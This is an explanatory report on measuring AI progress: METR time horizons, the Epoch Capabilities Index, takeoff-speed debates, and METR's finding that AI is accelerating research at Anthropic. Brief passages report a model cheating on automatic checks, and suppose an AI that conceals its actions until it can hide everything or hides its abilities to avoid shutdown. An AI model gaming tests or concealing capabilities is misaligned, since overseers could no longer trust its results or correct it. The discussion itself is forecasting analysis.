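After the correction, and with data up to April 2026, the figures Dror Poleg takes from METR's results are almost the same, at 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The 89-day figure is the least secure because it rests on the fewest models and depends heavily on the newest, which METR measures least precisely. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) looked at the same data in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which means growth of six to eight times a year.

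METR also found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fits the series much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a definite date. A levelling-off curve also fits poorly, as METR has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so a good fit so far doesn't show when growth will slow. One forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that recent gains came from rapidly increasing the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success, and that a company can't keep multiplying that share once it is large.

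### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks, though it still gives heavy weight to mathematics and programming. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026.

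Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. Epoch's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

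The change of pace in 2024 coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Most benchmarks use the same kind of checkable problems that developers train these models on, so Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

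In September 2026 the three highest ECI scores were 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of two points is about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. Each model looks like a small improvement when compared only with the one just before it, but over a year these improvements add up to about 14 points, nearly the whole distance between GPT-4 and o1.

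Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A gain of 14 points a year therefore corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold longer horizon, which agrees well with a doubling time of four to four and a half months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from the same models. The invented example of the steady climb has three doublings a year, which is close to the measured rate for coding tasks.

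Neither unit measures how useful a gain is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, as timed by how long people take. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If he is right, part of the growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models came easily, and the later doublings represent more progress than the earlier ones.

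### Why single benchmarks seem to jump

News about AI often makes progress look uneven because it usually covers results on a single test. Suppose most of a test's problems need an ability between 160 and 166 on the ECI scale. If the best models improve by 14 points a year, they will go from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly every problem in about five months. Their ability grew just as fast in the years before, when their scores stayed close to zero. A broad index avoids most of this effect because its tests vary in difficulty, so scores on only a few of them are rising steeply at any one time.

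Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from history to genetics, have risen from near chance to near the practical maximum. Random guessing scores 25%. Timothy Lee recounts that GPT-2 scored 32%, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. GPT-4.1 scored only 90% in 2025. Models were still improving, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

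AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within six months. The test is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 0.5% for the best leading model when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in early September.

The rise looks much steadier in odds, meaning the share of the test a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. The odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, so they roughly tripled every month in both periods. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, and the odds for a score near 0% depend on a handful of correct answers. But the results are what we would expect if models were improving steadily and the test's puzzles covered a narrow range of difficulty. Developers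 may also have trained their models on similar puzzles after the test came out, in which case part of the rise is specific to this kind of puzzle.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the model, passes its moves back and manages what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day, the foundation also tested Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, and it scored 99.9%. Comparing March's 0.5% with September's 99.9% therefore combines a change of model with a change of software. Measured in odds, switching the harness made a bigger difference than all the progress from March to September on the standard one. The higher score is a real gain for people who use Astra with OpenAI's software, but it doesn't measure how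 much models improved in those months.

### Limits of the time horizon

METR has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell where it would start to fail. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or twenty. Longer tasks are expensive to time. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs.

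Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed the automatic checks by cheating. METR estimates its 50% horizon at about 11 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

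Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed attempts by people and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out an error that grows with task length, which would. If METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

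Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe only a certain kind of work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the people who did them such a small and unrepresentative group, that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. It quotes METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score all of them, none involves other people or AI agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few punish a mistake.

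METR accepts much of this. It says that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would often be faster. It has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. But METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, even though the horizons there start from quite different levels. That is some evidence against Witkin's conclusion, since a trend that existed only in contrived software tasks shouldn't appear in other fields.

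METR published revised measurements on 20 November 2026, based on evaluations of publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did badly on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results concern skills close to the "research taste" that separates a Superhuman AI Researcher from an Automated Coder.

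### Real research work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work undermines the trend itself. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which he published in November 2026, uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes tasks that their own researchers give it. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data would give, because he allows for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates of the 80% horizon from ECI scores are far longer, at about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times). He adds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening. Google has published figures for only one period, so its growth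 can't be measured.

OpenAI's data support him on the level of ability. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with a horizon of 12 hours or more on METR's tasks should complete a much larger share of METR's tasks of those lengths. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

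The same report has more mixed evidence on growth. In March, agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. If we fit a curve like METR's to the two groups, taking their lengths as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. It doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is crude, especially at 80%, where it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than either group. But it suggests that Naam can be right about slow growth at 80% even though growth at 50% was fast.

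Uneven ability could produce this pattern. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a quarter of the tasks at every length are of a kind that agents can't do, their overall success rate can't exceed 75% at any length. They then have no 80% horizon, even if they are improving quickly at everything else. An 80% horizon for a mixed set of tasks therefore mainly measures the kinds of work that AI does worst.

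The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents do well and kept the rest for themselves. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, which is one reason to keep using it even though the tasks are artificial.

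Much of the 33-fold difference in level is also less surprising than it seems. Naam acknowledges that METR already expected specialists, who know the field and the project, to do some of its tasks up to ten times faster than its testers. That would leave a factor of about three to be explained by messier work and everything else. In their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that METR's trend has flaws but still considered it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo's forecast also allows for a gap between METR's scale and real work, since he expects an Automated Coder only once the 80% horizon on that scale reaches about a year. If that is a working year of 2,000 hours, dividing by 33 gives about 60 hours of real work.

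A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But if the 80% horizon on real tasks is growing as slowly as the rough calculation suggests, it doubles about every year and a half, and the gap will keep widening. Which horizon matters more depends on how easily people can check the work. A researcher who can quickly tell whether an experiment ran properly gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, because she can discard the failures and try again. If checking takes as long as doing the task herself, that agent is of little use to her. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

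## Will stronger AI arrive in jumps or along a smooth curve?

Broad measures of AI capability have climbed fairly steadily so far, but they could still jump as AI approaches the level of human researchers. Paul Christiano thinks a smooth climb is more likely, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a jump. They debated the question in 2021, after Yudkowsky wrote a point-by-point reply to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

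### Christiano's case for a smooth curve

Christiano argues that before anyone builds a system that does something extremely well, someone has usually built one that does it slightly worse. He claims that the slightly worse system is nearly as powerful, so an AI just short of superintelligence would already speed up economic growth and strengthen armies almost as much as superintelligence would.

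The last step of the argument is about competition. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transformed the world, since its owner would have earned six months of extraordinary profits. With many companies looking for such profits, a large improvement that they can afford shouldn't stay unused for long. The most powerful AI should therefore arrive after slightly weaker AI has already changed the world.

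This argument doesn't require progress to be slow. Christiano isn't certain of it, and gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Yudkowsky's case for sudden effects

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful systems have precursors, but he denies that they have nearly as much effect. One of his examples in Yudkowsky and Christiano is the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but nobody could have got useful power from it. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but if each leads to 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons after 10,000 generations. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to behave similarly, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great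 at it.

Other abilities are useful only once they are complete. The Wright brothers' prototypes didn't fly, so they couldn't be used even as slower aeroplanes. Similarly, an AI that wants to act against its developers has good reason to wait if it can hide only 95% of what it does. It loses that reason once it can hide everything, so a small improvement in concealment could completely change what it does.

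Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to hold back the effects of weaker AI. People can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly bring vaccines to patients any sooner. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around such obstacles.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can jump is human evolution. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase didn't make chimpanzees dramatically more capable than monkeys, but after the second, humans developed mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave easy improvements in those abilities unused for a long time. AI companies select directly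 for usefulness and should find such improvements early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but a company that cared about profit would already have had one.

Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to an ape's brain produced ability in a huge range of fields. Designs with that property therefore exist, and AI developers might find one. Christiano's reply doesn't rule this out. Competing companies are unlikely to leave a large improvement unused if they know how to look for it, but competition does much less to prevent a jump that comes from an idea nobody has had yet.

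Even the evolutionary jump to humans took about seven million years, counting from the last common ancestor with chimpanzees. That is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, which would count as a medium-speed takeoff. Astral Codex Ten makes a version of this comparison and rightly calls it forced, since there is no reason to think AI and evolution advance at proportional speeds.

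### What would separate the two views?

Both views are compatible with steady progress while AI is still well below human level, so early evidence can't easily decide between them. Christiano suggested AI revenue as a test in about 2023. On his view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the opposing view, explosive growth could begin when they earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, a range of six tenfold steps. If supporters of that view spread their probability evenly over the steps, reaching $100 billion without an explosion would rule out four of the six, which should shift the odds threefold in favour of a gradual takeoff.

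Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, objected that his view implies nothing about the revenue of today's AI. He thinks AGI will use a different kind of algorithm, so he would still expect a sudden takeoff even if today's systems became as important as the internet and then stopped improving. Christiano answered that Byrnes must at least expect existing AI not to transform the world first, so growing revenue should count somewhat against his view. Revenue is good evidence against the claim that AI will have little effect until takeoff, but weak evidence against a view that allows current AI to become very important and then level off.

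A more direct test will be possible once an AI can do most AI research. If Christiano is right, the best model from a few months earlier will already have been doing much of that work. If Yudkowsky is right, the earlier model will have helped only a little, even though it had most of the same technology. Developers' records of what each model contributed could distinguish these cases before AI becomes superintelligent, if there is enough time between the two models to compare them.

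### How often did past technologies jump?

Christiano cites chess programs and ships as precedents for his view, while Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons and Bitcoin for his. A systematic search for precedents is more informative than either set of examples. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the one AI Impacts carried out between 2015 and 2019.

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress from readers, friends and online questions, and also searched for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for historical data on measures each technology might have affected. They converted each new record into years of progress at the earlier rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed. For example, a gain worth 100 years of progress that took five years counted as a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was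 at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend.

Across 38 trends, they found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. Another five caused robust discontinuities of between ten and 100 years. Here are some of the technologies they examined:

| Technology | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Large jump, to 62.5 metres, after 7,000 years in which the record rose from 5 metres to 13 |
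| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Large jump, to about four times the speed of the fastest liners |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power compared with TNT | Large jump, from about 2 to about 4,500 |
| Penicillin | Deaths from syphilis in the United States | No jump of ten years or more |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network | Success at labelling images | Only a few years ahead of a short trend |
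| Chess programs | Playing strength | Smooth, with one point in 2008 about four years ahead |

Large jumps are rare. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity. But a single jump can add a lot of progress at once, and about 14% of all the progress in these trends came from such jumps. If we don't know where on the scale AI will become able to replace human researchers, the chance that it crosses that point during a large jump is closer to 14% than to 0.1%.

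Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, and they acknowledge that the sample is heavily skewed. Jumps were also more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which had 4.6 discontinuities of all kinds per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power but not clearly a jump in the cost of a given explosion. This fits Christiano's argument, because people usually care more about the overall value of a technology than about a single feature. But a single feature can decide a war, and the ability to deceive people or break into computers could be just as important in AI.

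The ten-year threshold also makes the study a poor guide to smaller jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ten years of progress would be 140 points, almost nine times the gap between GPT-4 and o1. A jump equal to two years of progress would be 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The researchers wouldn't have counted that as a discontinuity, but it could cover most of a medium-speed takeoff in one step.

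### A new way of learning

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a specific route to a sudden takeoff. Like Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes thinks large language models lack something essential and won't lead to AGI. He also thinks very little work will remain once someone finds the missing method.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet that one design, without modification, let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. An AI with such an algorithm could work out how to do a new job the way a person does, without needing a research project to prepare it for each one.

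He guesses that it could reach human level with about one gaming graphics chip, even for training. He also guesses that getting from a seemingly irrelevant version to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same progress with today's methods. If he is right, takeoff would be sudden even without the AI helping to improve itself.

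Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies are rarely invented years after they first become possible. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that people can fail to find something valuable for a long time. These examples show that his scenario is possible, but not that intelligence is such a case. AI Impacts considered a similar argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) and found it weak. Society has invented many simple things without causing a jump, so the argument works only if there is a separate reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple.

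Language models are useful even when weak because they learn mainly by imitating human writing. Byrnes thinks a method that doesn't rely on imitation would be of little use until it was close to superintelligence. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that developers could get useful results sooner by combining the new method with imitation or with existing language models. The combination would improve in smaller steps. Developers seem likely to try this if the methods are compatible, because companies already have the models and the data.

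A new method might also have more in common with today's than Byrnes expects. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes AI methods as a family tree, in which the common ancestor of AGI and language models could be recent or distant. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer, the design behind language models, from 2017. Developers could keep most of what they know about deep learning if AGI needed only a replacement for the transformer, but much less would carry over if it needed something as different as the brain. Byrnes's scenario would be more plausible in that second case.

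His numbers allow for more time than the word "sudden" suggests. His upper estimate of 30 person-years would take a team of 30 a year, or a team of 90 four months, if they could divide the work perfectly. The team might see AI improve through many intermediate stages, but governments and other companies would still have little warning, because they would have no reason to watch that team until late in the process.

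### Missing parts and unused hardware

A jump can also come from removing the last bottleneck in a system that is otherwise ready. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, calls this a case of "missing gears". Its example is emulating a whole human brain on a computer. An emulation that was 99% complete would probably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities.

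The first transatlantic flight shows how a record can jump without sudden progress in engineering. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Aeroplanes became faster and could fly further every year, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. When they could, many years of gradual improvement in speed appeared in the record at once.

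An AI that lacked only the ability to choose good experiments might suddenly get much better at research once it gained that ability. AI Impacts points out that people can make such jumps smaller by doing the missing part themselves. For example, drivers used computers for navigation long before cars could drive themselves. Similarly, a researcher who chooses the experiments can get much of the benefit of an AI that only runs them. This works less well when the AI is so fast that everything else has to wait for the human.

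Unused hardware could make a jump larger. If someone wrote software today that matched human researchers and ran on an ordinary computer, they could quickly run a huge number of copies. Training usually takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that had just trained such a system would already have the chips to run many copies. Researchers call this a hardware overhang.

AI Impacts argues that an overhang can amplify a jump but can't cause one. When a developer releases a new audio player, millions of people can install it at once, but they already have players that are nearly as good. Similarly, if AI has been improving gradually, the chips are already running models only slightly worse than the new one. An overhang is therefore most dangerous when combined with a new method like the one Byrnes expects. He thinks that when it arrives, the world may already have enough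 chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs at human level and speed.

### What the years since 2024 add

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the best recent test of how a new training method affects AI progress. GPT-4 set the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 126, in March 2023. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the top score would have reached about 140 in December 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 142, which put it only about three months ahead of that trend. The bigger change was in the rate of progress, which almost doubled. This calculation depends on a single starting point, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, before o1 was available. But it suggests that even an important new method can speed up progress without causing much of a jump.

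A sharp change in the rate of progress can still be a warning sign of a discontinuity. In AI Impacts' study, 15 trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a discontinuity. AI Impacts describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

Some people see a jump at Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR's time horizons can't show how large any jump was, because METR gives only a lower limit of 16 hours for Mythos. That limit is about what the trend predicts, since Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours would grow to 16 in about seven weeks at one doubling every four months. The true value for Mythos could be much higher.

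Later models suggest that the trend did not break. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the top score on Epoch's index rose by 16 points, or almost 15 points a year, the same rate as before. If Mythos was well ahead of the trend, its lead amounted to months of progress, and the frontier soon returned to the trend. This favours Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's for the range of abilities that AI has covered so far. It is much weaker evidence about Byrnes's scenario, because he expects another method to replace the family that all of these models belong to.

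### When smooth progress looks sudden

Outsiders see only the models that companies release or publish results for. Yudkowsky expects research prototypes to be much more advanced than any commercial product when AGI is close. Suppose that a company's best internal model improves steadily by 14 points a year, but the company stops releasing models for six months while it tests them for safety. When it releases the latest one, the public sees 7 points of progress at once, while the company's staff saw the same progress happen gradually.

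The apparent jump comes from a delay that grows and then shrinks. If every model came out six months after the company finished it, the public curve would have the same shape as the internal one, only later. But even a constant delay would hide more progress if research sped up. If AI research became five times faster, a six-month delay would hide two and a half years of progress at the old rate. METR's November 2026 measurements were based on publicly available models, so they don't rule out a faster climb inside the companies.

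AI systems might also conceal their abilities. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon. It would have reason to hide its progress for a year if it expected people to switch it off once they knew how capable it was. Even its developers could then mistake smooth growth for a jump.

Public attention can jump without a jump in capability. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the rate of progress is the same. The fame of many historical advances is out of proportion to the jump they caused. Eli Whitney's cotton gin is famous, but AI Impacts' patchy data suggest that two obscure earlier gins brought larger jumps in how much cotton a worker could clean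 in a day.

Widespread alarm after a model's release is poor evidence of a jump in capability. It helps more to know when the developer first had the model, how its scores compared with those of the internal models just before it, and whether all of them were tested with the same software.

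## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

In October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it was before October 2025, and AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. Both judgements come from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The judgements are very uncertain and cover only one company. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

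### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic shared data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, estimates of how much more efficient its algorithms had become, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own, better successors.) Anthropic refused a few requests.

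The Indian Express reports that METR saw scores for three recent unreleased models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place them on the same timeline as released models by using the date when most employees gained access. If METR had dated old models by public release and new ones by internal use, recent progress would have looked faster than it was. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test scores.

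METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Current rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
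| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the statistical noise within one method of analysis. Changing the method produces the wider range in the second row, so the interval alone makes the result look more certain than it is. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier figure of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR's staff disagreed among themselves, though most of those on the project came to accept a doubling.

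METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall rate has doubled, AI alone accounts for a speedup factor of 1.8. If the overall factor is only 1.4 and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI's factor is 1.2. Someone who accepts all of METR's data could defend either number, and the two imply very different timelines for AI transforming research.

METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Without such shortages, the acceleration could continue, but each round of AI help wouldn't necessarily produce a larger one.

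### How METR inferred that AI was the cause

METR started from the view that a large acceleration would be surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, gives METR's reasoning. Research usually brings diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so a sharp rise in the overall pace would probably require some other research input to grow a great deal. METR therefore looked for an input that had grown that much.

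METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the change of pace. Anthropic has been using more compute every year, but steady growth in compute would produce steady improvement. If a company triples its training compute every year, and each tripling adds the same number of points to its models' scores, compute adds the same number of points every year. That number would double only if the company started multiplying its compute much faster, and METR is confident that Anthropic did not.

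The remaining possible causes of the speed-up are people, data, new ideas and AI. In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work, mainly by assisting them.

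How long the speed-up has lasted is weaker evidence that AI is causing it than it seems. The faster pace that began in April 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, has now lasted more than two years. AI assistance can hardly have caused it, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that code output per engineer didn't start rising until 2025. A new training method therefore raised the rate of progress for years with little help from AI, and another could have started doing the same in late 2025.

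METR may have had good reason to reject this explanation at Anthropic. In its full analysis, METR estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and algorithmic progress, and it could see how the company's algorithms had improved. But Anthropic redacted those estimates. Readers can follow why METR excluded training compute, but they mostly have to trust its judgement for the step from "something else" to "about 80% AI".

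### Where the estimate could be wrong

The factor of 1.9 depends as much on how slow progress was before October 2025 as on how fast it has been since. METR says Anthropic appears to have made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. That earlier period includes about six months before reasoning models sped up progress across the industry. If Anthropic's models had gained 8 points a year in those months and 15 a year afterwards, like the best models on Epoch's index, they would have averaged about 13 points a year. A current rate of 25 points a year would then be 1.9 times that average, but only 1.7 times the rate since April 2024. METR's overall judgement that progress has doubled in speed largely avoids this problem because it starts from March 2024.

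METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow for other reasons. A company that starts behind its rivals can improve quickly by using methods that others have already found. Its models then improve faster even if progress in the industry's best models does not speed up.

The estimate of 1.4 for all developers could be a sign of this. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the real acceleration smaller than 1.9. In the example above, an earlier rate of 18 points a year instead of 13 would lower the factor to 1.4. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then reflect real ability less accurately, and including them could hide part of the acceleration. The public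 evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

The best public scores on Epoch's index show even less acceleration, having followed the same trend since 2024. Thezvi concedes that one could argue from released models alone that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. The unreleased models rule out that reading of Anthropic's data, if their scores are accurate. They also make METR's estimate testable, because Anthropic's public scores should rise well above the old trend once it releases models this strong. If they don't, either the internal scores were misleading or the speed-up was temporary.

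METR limits its conclusion to the "well-specified tasks" that benchmarks mostly measure, because models may not have improved twice as fast at choosing a research direction or judging a surprising result. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of the tests, so fewer questions are hard enough to distinguish one model from the next.

METR's estimate could also be too low. METR says that some growth rates may have risen further in recent months, and that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. METR may also have given too little weight to how much more research AI is about to automate.

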